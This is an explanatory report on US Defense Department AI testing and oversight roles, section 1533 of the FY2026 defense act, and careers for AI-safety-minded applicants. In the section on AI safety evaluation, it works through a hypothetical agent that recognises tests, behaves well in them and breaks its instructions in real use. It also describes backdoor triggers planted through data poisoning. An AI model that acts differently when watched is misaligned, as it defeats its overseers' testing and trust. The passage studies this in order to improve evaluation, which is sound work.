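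The team can add other items. The law doesn't name the five principles of 2020, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) takes the fourth item to mean the department's own AI principles. If Hegseth replaced the five principles, the framework would still have to cover ethical principles, but perhaps not the same ones.

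The item on time periods may be important. The January 2026 strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their release, so within weeks an assessment could describe a model that is no longer in use. The framework could set an expiry date for assessments, or require staff to repeat certain tests whenever the model changes.

The team also has to write guidelines for evaluating models before the department buys them, and a process for approving particular uses. It must match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the use, so software that suggests targets should get more testing than a program that schedules meetings. If the team borrowed from the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, the new guidelines and process could become a successor to it with legal backing.

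The CDAO's chief leads the team, although the office's Responsible AI Division is short of staff. The other members must include representatives of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the chief information officers, the services' acquisition chiefs, and the AI leaders of the services, combatant commands and Joint Staff. Neither the operational test office nor the department's lawyers are on the list, though both have seats on the autonomous weapons working group. The Secretary can add them, and it would make little sense to leave the testers off a team that writes testing procedures.

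Congress set no minimum standard for performance. Basumallik and colleagues think this is understandable, since a number in a law would soon be out of date, but they would have liked more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures". A bigger limitation is that section 1533 lets the department decide whether to fix or withdraw a system that does badly, though a poor assessment might embarrass a programme manager or give a commander reason to stop using the system.

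### What counts as a major system

The Secretary must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system, which has to meet three conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is in the high-impact security category or whose compromise would do serious harm to operations, assets or people.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as administration and human resources.

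Systems that exist only for research or testing, and that nobody has deployed for operational use, don't count.

The chatbot portal GenAI.mil almost certainly meets the definition. It handles sensitive information, so a breach could do serious harm. It reportedly has a million users, 2,000 times the threshold. Staff use it for everyday office work, which meets the third condition. It is less clear whether the department would assess the portal once or assess each model on it separately. A single assessment would be of little use to someone choosing between Gemini and Grok.

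Suppose 40 analysts in one Army division use the vehicle-finding software. The software supports military operations, and tampering with it could do serious harm, but it has too few users to be major. Twelve such divisions would have 480 users, which is still too few. A thirteenth would bring the total to 520 and make an assessment compulsory, although the software would be no more dangerous to the people under the drone. The law doesn't define "user", so the department might also reach 500 by counting commanders who act on the software's marks.

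The threshold keeps the workload manageable, but the number of users is a poor measure of risk. A scheduling tool with 600 users could count as major even though an armed drone with 50 operators could not. The directive would at least require a senior review of the drone, but neither rule would cover the vehicle-finding software.

Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful AI may be available to only a few people, and that the exclusions may cover the cases with the highest stakes. The department can use the framework for smaller systems, and a sensible official would do so for anything involved in targeting, but the law doesn't require it.

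### The deadlines and the missing team

| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team. |
| January 1, 2027 | The Secretary chooses "functional leads", organizations that take charge of AI in particular fields. |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework. |
| January 1, 2028 | The department finishes assessing its major AI systems. |
| June 30, 2030 | The Secretary names a successor to the team. |
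| December 31, 2030 | The team ends. |

The law already makes the CDAO the functional lead for business systems. The Secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. After the team ends, the Secretary must also send the committees annual reports on the successor's work for three years.

It is unclear whether the team exists. The deadline for creating it passed six months ago, but the law requires only a briefing to Congress, not a public announcement, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline. The same act required the department to create a separate AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1 to prepare for advanced AI. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of whether that committee existed. The department may not be announcing such groups.

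There is also no public list of who staffs the team. Section 1533 names the offices that must send representatives but provides no new posts or money. The members will presumably keep their existing jobs, and more junior staff will probably do much of the drafting. Someone who wants to work on the framework would have a better chance by getting a job in one of those offices than by looking for a vacancy on the team.

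The team has a year to write the framework, but the department then has only seven months to assess every major system. There is no public count of major systems. If there were 60, the department would have to finish about two a week. It could save time by starting assessments with a draft of the framework or by accepting other agencies' results. Otherwise, staff may fill in forms from old test reports instead of running new tests.

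Basumallik and colleagues also wonder how the framework will fit with Trump's June memorandum, which gave the department 120 days to review how it buys AI models. That deadline fell in early October 2026, eight months before the framework is due. By the time the framework is finished, the department may already have buying rules that the team has to accommodate.

### Proposals in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

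Congress may change both rules before the first assessments are finished. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill late on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own on June 10. The Center for American Progress was still asking for stronger protections on October 22, when it published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. An undated POGO article described the bill as "almost done". It is unclear which AI provisions will be in the final text.

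Both committees want the department to keep a record of AI failures. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which summarizes the subcommittee's text from May, the House version would create a programme to report, track, analyze and fix incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation. The Senate version would set up a repository that also covers near misses. If an analyst noticed just in time that the software had marked an ambulance as a military truck, testers in another service could read about the error and check their own model for the same fault. The repository would only work if units reported their mistakes, which they may be reluctant to do if they expect blame.

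The House bill would also require the CDAO to write a framework for deploying AI models rapidly on the department's shared platforms. This could overlap with the framework in section 1533, since the same office would lead both. Combining them would make sense, but rapid deployment might then get most of the attention.

The House would give the department a year to revise its policies on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The new rules would extend to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The rules would almost certainly cover the vehicle-finding software, however many users it has, and require testing, human involvement and quick retesting after changes.

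The Senate committee went further and wrote detailed rules into its bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The rules largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

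The operational test office would have to make sure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would have far fewer resources to carry out its new legal duty.

Basumallik and colleagues noticed that the Senate text also doesn't directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. If the senior review became law without a waiver, the Deputy Secretary might no longer be able to skip it, even in a war. The department would probably ask Congress for an exception, and the negotiators would have to decide how urgent a need must be to qualify and who should be told about it.

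## How much authority each role holds

People in these jobs produce findings, and a more senior official decides what to do about them. Very few can stop the Pentagon from fielding a system. The jobs differ in whether programme staff have to answer their questions, who can set their findings aside, and whether anyone outside the department hears about those findings.

The table compares six roles. The column on the Barrier Removal Board follows the wording of the Department of War's January 2026 strategy because no published decision shows how broadly the Board interprets "non-statutory requirements".

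| Role | Source of authority | What the person can require | Who can overrule them | Can the Board waive it? | Who outside the department sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component's Responsible AI lead | 2021 memo and 2022 Pathway (guidance) | Nothing department-wide, though the component's own rules may add powers | The programme manager or the component's leaders | Yes, but there is little to waive | Usually nobody |
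| CDAO assurance staff | The CDAO's charter (directive) | Nothing themselves, but the CDAO can order the release of data | The CDAO's chief, then the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | Usually nobody, unless the CDAO publishes a summary |
| Service tester | DoD Manual 5000.101 and service rules | Access to training data, a separate test set, and trials with ordinary users | Officials who grant exceptions or approve fielding | Yes, except for tests that the law requires | Congress, if the operational test office reports on the system |
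| Action officer, operational test office | Law | Through the director: data, observers and, for major programmes, an approved plan before operational testing | The director. Department leaders can also field a system despite a bad report | Not the legal powers, but possibly rules that exist only in manuals | The defense committees |
| Staff member on an autonomous-weapons review | Directive 3000.09 | Evidence on each item, on behalf of the senior officials | The three senior officials, or the Deputy Secretary in an urgent military need | In principle, yes | The defense committees, through annual reports and notices of waivers |
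| Section 1533 team | Law | A common framework, which the Secretary must use to assess major AI systems | The Secretary | Not the duty to assess, but possibly items the team adds | The defense committees, through progress briefings |

An action officer's powers belong to the director, so they have little effect if the director won't use them. They extend beyond the oversight list because the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the services to promptly send the director the results of all their operational tests. An action officer could therefore learn about a problem in a programme that the office doesn't follow, if someone has time to read the results.

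The section 1533 team may turn out weaker than its legal basis suggests. Congress intended it both to help the department evaluate AI models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement". AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the required briefings cover the Secretary's progress in carrying out the section. The committees could therefore hear that the department had finished every assessment without learning which systems did badly.

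GAO can examine any of this work, but it is slow. Its audit of Responsible AI took two years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

### A fault found a week before fielding

Suppose the Army is about to give its vehicle-finding software to a division moving to a mountainous region. The testers used video of desert, farmland and towns but had none of narrow valleys, where vehicles sit in deep shadow for much of the day. A week before fielding, an engineer tries the software on 20 separate clips from an old mountain exercise, and it finds the vehicle in only 12.

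The Army requires 90%. If the software met that standard in the valleys, it would do this badly in only about one in 2,400 such tests, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. A week is enough time to confirm the fault but probably not to fix it. The developers need valley footage to retrain the model, and the testers then need different valley footage to check the new version. To show with 90% confidence that it meets the requirement, they need at least 22 independent clips with no misses.

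The Army's Responsible AI lead can write up a fault as a Statement of Concern and ask who will accept the risk. If the programme manager doesn't reply, the lead has no department-wide rule to enforce but can still go to a senior Army officer. This may work well if the lead and the officer know each other.

The CDAO's assurance staff can help find the cause. They might darken parts of the desert images and check whether the software starts missing vehicles there too. They can also ask their chief to use a power that Hegseth created to speed up AI. The January strategy authorizes the CDAO to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Any component that refuses a CDAO data request must justify the refusal within seven days to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. If the Air Force has a thousand valley clips, the Army's testers could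 get them this way, although a reluctant Air Force office could wait the full seven days before justifying a refusal.

The Army's testers have a stronger position, because the manual requires test scenes that represent real operations. They can report that the tests did not meet this requirement and that nobody has shown the software to be effective in mountains. The programme manager can ask the operational test office for an exception and, if it refuses, could try the Barrier Removal Board. Under the U.S. Code, the office's director writes the department's operational testing procedures "by authority of the Secretary of Defense", which may be why a board that the Secretary created can set some of them aside.

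Whether an action officer gets involved depends largely on how the Army bought the software. If it used the middle-tier route, an action officer probably won't be involved, because the operational test office watches few middle-tier programmes. If the office does watch the software, the action officer can get the 20 clips and all the earlier results, and take the problem to the director. The director can then write to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

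For a major programme, the director must also make sure that safety concerns from operational testing reach the programme manager in time to affect the purchase, but can't order the Army to wait. If the Army fields the software before the full-production decision, the division may already be using it when the director's report reaches Congress.

The autonomous-weapons reviewers are not involved in this case, because an analyst checks every mark. If the Army had put the same model on an armed drone that chose its own targets, the reviewers could tell the three senior officials that the tests did not cover the conditions of use. The drone would need approval from all three officials, so one refusal would block it unless the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver. If the officials had already approved the drone for desert use, a reviewer could argue that the mountains were different enough to require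 a new review.

The section 1533 team can do nothing this week because its framework isn't due until June 2027. With only 40 users, the software wouldn't count as a major system anyway. The team could help with later cases by requiring every assessment to list the terrain its evidence covers.

The Army official who approves fielding makes the decision, and the division's commander can then choose not to use the software. A dispute over the testing rules might go up to Michael's Board.

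The official would probably field the software on time with a warning about valleys. This would be a reasonable compromise for a division flying mostly over farmland. For a division in the mountains, a ban on valley use would remove most of the software's value, so the official may be tempted to write "use with caution" instead, which would leave an analyst on a night shift to work out what that meant.

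### What a law protects

Oversight jobs that Congress created are not always secure. The director of the operational test office had the same legal duties after the May 2025 memo as before it, but the office lost most of its staff. Congress had protected those duties much better than the resources needed to perform them.

**Posts.** The U.S. Code entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff" but gives no number, and in practice the department decided what was sufficient. By January 2026, the office's authorized civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 45, or 36% of the former number. A month later, the Responsible AI Division had filled three (30%) of the ten posts it was given by a memo. The legal guarantee doesn't seem to have made much difference to staffing, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts authorized posts, the other counts filled posts, and the division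 is small.

The President's budget must show the office's planned spending separately, which makes a cut easy to notice but doesn't prevent one. In its August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) said the reorganization had cut the budget by almost 80%. Congress then required the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties, but the Pentagon's next request reportedly would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The department may argue that the smaller amount is enough, and the law doesn't name anyone else to judge whether it is.

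**Data.** The director has a broad right to test data, including the records behind any computer simulation that the services want to use as evidence. Even so, DOT&E (2010) had to send a memo explaining that the office needed both raw and processed data on time. After the 2025 cuts, action officers still had the right to the data but for a time could not get into the archive.

**Rank.** Congress made the director a presidential appointee but did not protect the senior deputies. According to GAO findings quoted by Senator Warren's office, these deputies helped the office in arguments with the services and kept its work going when directors and administrations changed. A GS-15 action officer has the same legal right to a document as a senior executive did, but a general can more easily ignore the GS-15's request.

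The department could shrink the test office with a memo, but the law prevented it from abolishing the office or giving its legal duties to someone more agreeable. Congress also had a clear reason to object, and within about a year it had passed new protections and received a GAO audit. By contrast, the Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024, and GAO's public report on the gap came out almost two years later. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hegseth announced the cuts to the test office, while councils usually stop meeting without an announcement. But the council had no charter, so it could stop meeting without breaking any rule.

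The law may also reveal what the Barrier Removal Board does, because it requires the director to report to Congress each year on waivers of testing requirements, departures from them, and any concerns these raise. The next report is due by January 31, 2027, and will be the first to cover months in which the Board could have been operating. It should mention any operational testing rule the Board waived in that time, if the office knew about the waiver and had someone to look into it.

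Policy can also last a long time. The autonomous weapons directive, issued in 2012, has survived three changes of administration. But President Trump could order the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, whereas only Congress can change the operational test director's duties. So the usual advice is right about the duties and the reports to Congress, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular job will exist next year.

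Congress could set a minimum number of posts, but the number would go out of date and the department could leave the posts empty. Congress might do better to pay more attention to the director's view of what the work needs. The annual report already has to include the director's comments on test resources and funding. But the President can dismiss a director who complains too much, as long as he tells Congress why.

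### The case for being useful early

Some people who have done this work would object that the mountain example starts too late. By the last week, the developers have spent most of the money and the division has trained with the software, so raising a problem threatens a plan that many people depend on. A year earlier, an adviser could have asked where the division would fly, and the Army could have added some valleys to the test flights at little cost. On this view, advisers gain influence by being helpful. Formal powers may even reduce that influence, because teams are slower to show their problems to someone who can delay their work.

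The case Matthew Johnson made for assurance as acting chief of the Responsible AI Division fits this view, and so does the 2024 briefing in which the CDAO's testers offered programmes their tools. The argument makes sense, although both accounts come from people promoting their own office's services and neither proves that early advice changed a particular weapon.

According to its own record, the operational test office rarely rejects a test plan and more often approves one with conditions, such as adding arctic trials. Its staff have the strongest legal powers, yet they do much of their work by negotiating improvements.

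Operational testers' negotiating position depends on the power to refuse. A programme manager takes their request for arctic trials seriously because operational testing can't start until the director signs the plan. The CDAO's testers had no such power, and they wanted some of their advice to become policy so that contractors couldn't dismiss it so easily. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on helpfulness alone, because their whole approach was to be helpful.

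Testers who act as advisers also depend on programmes to consult them, and GAO found that programmes often plan a purchase without doing so. If the contract doesn't give testers the data they need, goodwill towards them is little help later. According to Senator Warren's office, by August 2026 the department and the services had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations on testing that GAO made in December 2025.

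Early advice probably prevents more faults than late objections, because most changes are easier to make early on. Formal authority matters most when nobody asked for the advice or the team ignored it. It also helps to have a different person do the late check, because an adviser who helped choose the test terrain may be slow to admit that it left out the valleys.

The United Kingdom gives part of this work to people who are already senior. MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence directive known as JSP 936, requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams on medium- or high-risk projects must tell this officer about their AI, and the remaining ethical risk determines who must approve it, from local managers up to ministers. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, its development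 or deployment "must be halted in a safe manner" until people can manage them. The Pentagon's general AI guidance has no close equivalent to this rule, which might apply to the vehicle-finding software, depending on how much harm its misses could cause. But JSP 936 is policy, not law, and its cover note calls it an "aiming point" that teams may not yet be able to meet in full. It also doesn't make the Senior Officer responsible for ordering the halt. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical" and says that these officers don't test or certify systems. They are closer to a Pentagon component's Responsible AI lead than to an action officer, but they have more rank and must submit a yearly assurance statement backed by evidence that others can audit. The ministry published a summary of those statements in October 2025.

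## Why these jobs attract people concerned with AI safety, and how well the reasons hold

People who work on AI safety try to prevent serious harm from AI, including harm from future systems that nobody can control. Some of them look for government jobs, and the job boards they use now include Department of Defense jobs. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which lists jobs for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, advertised for a computer scientist to test AI at Fort Belvoir, a military base in Virginia. The board listed the job, which paid $121,785 to $158,322 a year, under "AI safety & policy".

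80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want careers with a large social benefit, is more cautious. Its guide *The US AI policy landscape* includes the Department of Defense among its "especially promising" options. Its undated career review, *AI policy in the US government*, also lists the department as relevant, but warns of "significant potential for harm" and says that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many roles there. Both can be right, since a department can matter a great deal even if most of its jobs are poor choices.

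Emerging Technology Policy Careers, a website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, has guides to the department and to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The versions in the institute's podcast, *US Federal Agency Profiles*, date from August and October 2024. They are useful for learning how the department works but predate the cuts to the operational test office, the CDAO's move and the January 2026 strategy.

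The case for these jobs rests on five claims: the work resembles AI safety evaluation, staff see consequential systems before anyone uses them, so few people do the work that one more person makes a difference, staff have a say in decisions, and the skills are useful elsewhere. Former staff who have publicly described the work mostly talk about what they did, not why they took the job, so it is hard to tell how many were motivated by AI safety.

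### How close the work is to AI safety evaluation

AI companies and independent research groups test advanced models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm. The table compares this work with the Pentagon's.

| Task | In the Pentagon jobs | In AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Choosing scenes, users and sample sizes that represent a mission | Choosing tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network |
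| Red-teaming | Attacking a model with misleading patterns, corrupted data or difficult prompts | Trying to get a model to give dangerous help or get around its restrictions |
| Monitoring | Watching for falling performance and unfamiliar inputs | Watching an AI agent's actions for signs that it is working against its instructions |
| Safety cases | Arguing from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use | Arguing from evidence that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it |
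| Deception and power-seeking | No clear equivalent in the AI testing manual | Testing whether a model hides its abilities or aims, or tries to gain access that nobody gave it |

The engineering tasks are very similar to those in AI safety work. In 2026 the US Department of War advertised another job at Fort Belvoir, *Responsible AI Engineer*. The engineer designs guardrails for users, logging, monitoring and controls on what a model's output can do, and assesses whether the safeguards and test evidence are adequate. Someone who secures AI agents at a company would recognize most of this work. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists the skills for the official tester role, including finding "low-probability, high-impact risks" in training data, which is also a familiar concern in AI safety.

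The last row of the table shows the main gap. The department's usual testing assumes that a system will behave the same way in service as in the test if conditions are similar. That is reasonable for software that marks vehicles, which can't distinguish a test from a mission, but an advanced AI agent might be able to.

Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 20% of real tasks, but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only 1% of test trials (20% of the 5% it doesn't recognize). It would therefore have about an 80% chance of completing 22 trials without a failure, which would normally support a claim of 90% reliability. If it couldn't recognize tests, that chance would be less than 1%. Running more of the same trials is an inefficient way to find this fault. Researchers also need tests that the agent can't distinguish from real work, or ways to examine how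 it reaches its decisions.

The closest thing in the Pentagon's testing manual is data poisoning. An attacker can corrupt training data so that a model works normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a roof. A tester who looks for these triggers already has to think about a fault that ordinary tests would miss.

People who want to study deceptive or power-seeking models directly will probably find more of this work elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is developing ways to test for loss-of-control scenarios. Horizon's June 2026 review, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, may work on methods for evaluating and controlling AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the Pentagon, is helping to build a classified benchmark of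 models' hacking abilities. Horizon thought some evaluation work might be shifting to the NSA from the Commerce center, whose future role was uncertain.

The resemblance may even be a drawback. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists have replaced traditional safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own, lowering the standard that military AI has to meet. It calls for all AI in defense systems to meet established risk thresholds, including the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. If the paper is right, a newcomer from an AI company has more to learn from an experienced weapons tester than to teach. The criticism seems fair for red-teaming, which produces a list of problems but no failure rate to compare with a threshold. But established methods were not designed for a system that might behave differently in a test than in use,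 so the department needs people who know both fields.

### Seeing systems before they are used

Testers at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the CDAO's predecessor, had an unusually good view of its AI products. In May 2020, the JAIC reported that its test team worked on every AI product it made, from the algorithm to operational use. For a logistics project, the team bought software that ran competing companies' models on representative data, to help it recommend which to field. Scott Mastin, who worked on Project Maven and at the CDAO, writes that he was "in the room where decisions are made" about whether AI was reliable enough to deploy. He is advertising his consultancy, so he has a reason to make the role sound important, but his account fits the JAIC's description of its team.

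People in other jobs see much less. An action officer in the operational test office follows only the programmes on the office's list, and a Responsible AI specialist may hear about a system only if its team asks for help.

Testers may also get little time with a system. In an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticized the department's contracts for commercial models from four companies. She said that testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the contracts' timescales. She also argued, based on public results, that the four models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. Models have improved a lot since then, but her point about time applies even more to the department's later order to deploy new models within 30 days.

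The systems are consequential. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spent years covering Maven, discussed AI-assisted targeting on GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026). According to the programme's summary, the algorithms fail when the battlefield changes, and operators click through recommendations with little ability to question them.

In *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*, Schick reports that Craig Martell, who used to run the CDAO, blamed such failures on either the wrong training data or a world that had changed since training, as it constantly does in war. Testers can catch the wrong training data before a system is fielded, but they can only guess how the world will change afterwards. For someone who wants to prevent harm, monitoring systems already in service may therefore be just as useful as testing new ones, even if it sounds less important.

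### Whether one more person matters

Horizon argues that some agencies with important duties under the June 2026 presidential orders have "only a small handful" of full-time AI staff, if that, so one more expert can noticeably expand what an office can do. Horizon was recruiting for its own fellowship when it made this argument, but the Responsible AI Division, with seven of its ten posts empty, fits the description.

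Published research suggests that expertise is scarce too. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that studies benchmarking large language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defense. If that share held in 2025, roughly 160 of that year's studies were about defense. Most defense benchmarks covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. CSIS ran a simple search of one research-paper website, so the numbers are rough, and classified work wouldn't appear in them. Still, a tester who needs a good benchmark for a task such as summarizing intelligence reports may well have to build one.

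But an office can be short of staff without being short of applicants. The Responsible AI Division didn't expect to fill its vacancies, however many good people applied. The operational test office laid off experienced staff in 2025, and some of them are presumably competing for similar jobs. An applicant who wins an existing post takes it from the runner-up. If the runner-up would have found eight serious faults in a year and the winner finds nine, hiring the winner means that one more fault is found.

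That difference will be larger where few people qualify. Most federal posts require US citizenship, many also require a security clearance, and good candidates understand both machine learning and testing. Temporary programmes can also add a person to an office that has no vacancy. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in federal offices, and the government's Tech Force was recruiting about 1,000 technology specialists in June 2026.

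80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior role. That seems right for someone who wants to change policy, but the delay matters less for a tester, who can find a dangerous fault at any grade.

### How much say the post carries

Most of these staff produce findings for a more senior official, so their influence depends on persuasion. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether a workplace controls money or rules directly, or can "reliably influence those that do." The operational test office has some direct control, because some tests can't begin without its director's approval. The Responsible AI Division has to rely on influencing those who have such control.

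The career review is fairly optimistic about persuading decision makers. It argues that they often defer to experts, so even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference. Horizon adds that technical and policy jobs are becoming harder to tell apart, since officials increasingly need technical staff for quick judgments.

Jane Pinelis, who led the JAIC's test team and then its AI assurance work, told DefenseScoop in January 2022 that soldiers, purchasing officials and allies each need different evidence before they trust a system. If the Army's vehicle-finding software misses trucks in deep valleys, for example, a commander mainly needs to know where not to use it. A purchasing official needs to know that the contractor should supply valley footage, and an ally may want the test records. A tester who just sends all three the same 80-page report will probably have less influence.

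This skill is useful only if the audience wants the evidence, and the CDAO now recruits for speed. An older job description in DoD's *Strategy and Policy Directorate* included advising on ethics and helping write policies on AI safety, assurance and testing. The CDAO's 2026 advertisement for a *Chief AI Architect* reads, "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." The comparison is a little unfair, because an architect's job is to build things. But a tester who joins a team hired on those terms will probably spend a lot of time justifying delays.

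### Using the skills elsewhere

Pinelis is the best example of a career that went well after the Pentagon. She has a doctorate in statistics and was the CDAO's first chief of AI assurance, overseeing testing and Responsible AI. She went on to lead a group of AI scientists and analysts who develop and assure AI for the department, according to CSIS's *Jane Pinelis*. Mastin started a consultancy that specializes in testing AI for defense. Two other former heads of assurance at the CDAO moved on to delivering GenAI.mil.

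All four stayed in defense, so their careers are better evidence that the skills transfer within defense than that an AI company or safety group would want those skills. They were also unusually successful, and people who struggled to find their next job are less likely to have a public biography.

There is some demand outside the department. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advertised for a *US/National Security Specialist* to work with the US government and defense agencies. The salary was $150,000 to $240,000 a year, compared with a maximum of about $158,000 for the testing job at Fort Belvoir. But Apollo wanted someone to build relationships and contribute to policy, not run tests.

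Auditing AI companies may be a better match. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Like Pentagon testers, a good auditor has to get data from a reluctant company, keep some tests secret from the developers and judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

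They would have more to learn about the systems themselves. The companies also promised controls to monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls require knowledge of AI agents, which someone who has spent five years testing image recognition may not have.

The number of jobs is also unclear. The companies' commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The six companies could each hire a different firm or all share one, and those firms might use staff they already have. The agreement is a reason to expect more demand for people who can check AI, but a weak reason to take a Pentagon job now in the hope of becoming an auditor later.

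Secrecy makes changing jobs harder, because a tester can't show a new employer a classified report. But 80,000 Hours calls a security clearance a "highly valuable credential" for other jobs that require one. A clearance helps most with moves within national security.

### The danger of lending approval

Someone could do this work well and still make things worse. The Pentagon promoted Responsible AI partly as a way to get AI into use sooner, and most people in these jobs can't stop a system they think is unsafe. Their main effect might be to reassure everyone else. If a briefing slide reads "Responsible AI assessment complete", a commander may take that as approval, even if the assessment found serious problems.

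80,000 Hours warns that government AI staff in general can unintentionally give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* suggests that even a careful assessment will give false comfort if its method sets too low a standard.

Testing can lead to more errors overall even when it makes a tool more reliable. Suppose testing leads the developers to halve a tool's error rate, from 10% of missions to 5%. If commanders would have used the untested tool on 10 missions but use the tested one on 100, the expected number of errors rises from one to five. The benefits of the other 95 missions may justify the added errors, but the result defeats the tester's aim of reducing the number of mistakes.

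The best reply is that trust earned by testing makes restraint possible, because commanders who have seen a tester approve good systems have a reason to listen when the same tester objects to a bad one. Test results also let commanders limit a system's use, for example to daylight, rather than use it everywhere or not at all. If everyone with doubts refused these jobs, the department would probably still field the systems, with fewer people looking for faults.

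The operational test office's record offers some support for this, since the office has rated some systems ineffective despite being part of the department. But it has legal powers that Responsible AI staff lack. There is no well-documented public case in which a Responsible AI assessment led the Pentagon to withdraw or restrict a system. Such a case might well stay secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that it never happens.

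The reply also assumes that people will avoid a system they don't trust, which gives the department a reason to wait for the tests. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that rushing evaluation to meet the 30-day deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust a model and will bypass it in the field if nobody has worked out how it fails.

Manson's account of operators clicking through AI recommendations suggests the opposite. Both could be true, since people may avoid a clumsy tool when they have time to do the work themselves and accept whatever it suggests when they are in a hurry. But if people will use a system without good evidence that it works, the department can get them to adopt it quickly without earning their trust, and testers lose much of their bargaining power.

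The reply is convincing for testers whose findings reach someone able and willing to act on them. It is much weaker for advisers whose reports go only to a programme manager with a deadline, especially under the January 2026 strategy, which treats slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

Staff can reduce the risk of appearing to approve a system by writing findings that are hard to misread. "We tested version 4 in daylight over farmland and did not test it in mountains" is much harder to mistake for general approval than "assessment complete". This helps only if the sentence is still in the version that the decision maker reads.

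### What to find out about a particular post

Jobs with the same title can carry real influence in one office and amount to paperwork in another. An applicant can find out some of this from public documents and the rest by asking.

| Subject | What to look for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The law, directive or memo that sets out the office's duties | Who could end these duties, and would they have to tell Congress? |
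| Signature | Any reports the office has published | Who signs the findings, and is that person also responsible for delivering the system? |
| Funding | The office's line in the latest budget request | Is the post permanent, and does the programme under test pay for it? |
| Data | The rules and contracts that give testers access | Will the tester get the training data, the raw results and a separate test set? |
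| Turnover | Old and new organization charts, leadership pages and news reports | Why is the post empty, and how long did the last two people stay? |

The question about signatures is probably the most revealing. The Responsible AI engineer at Fort Belvoir has to judge whether test evidence is adequate, so an applicant could ask for an example of evidence the office found inadequate and ask what happened next. A manager may have to leave out the details, but should be able to say whether the programme ran more tests. It would be a bad sign if nobody could think of a case.

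Work can continue after its line disappears from budget documents, as may have happened with the CDAO's small account for Responsible AI and assurance, so applicants should ask which account funds the salary now and whether the money is approved for next year.

Applicants won't get some answers about data until they have a security clearance, which can take many months, according to 80,000 Hours. But an office can usually say in general terms whether its testers can examine the internals of commercial models or only their outputs, and whether they have working test software on the classified network. If testers see only outputs and have no working software there, a new hire may spend the first year asking for access instead of testing.

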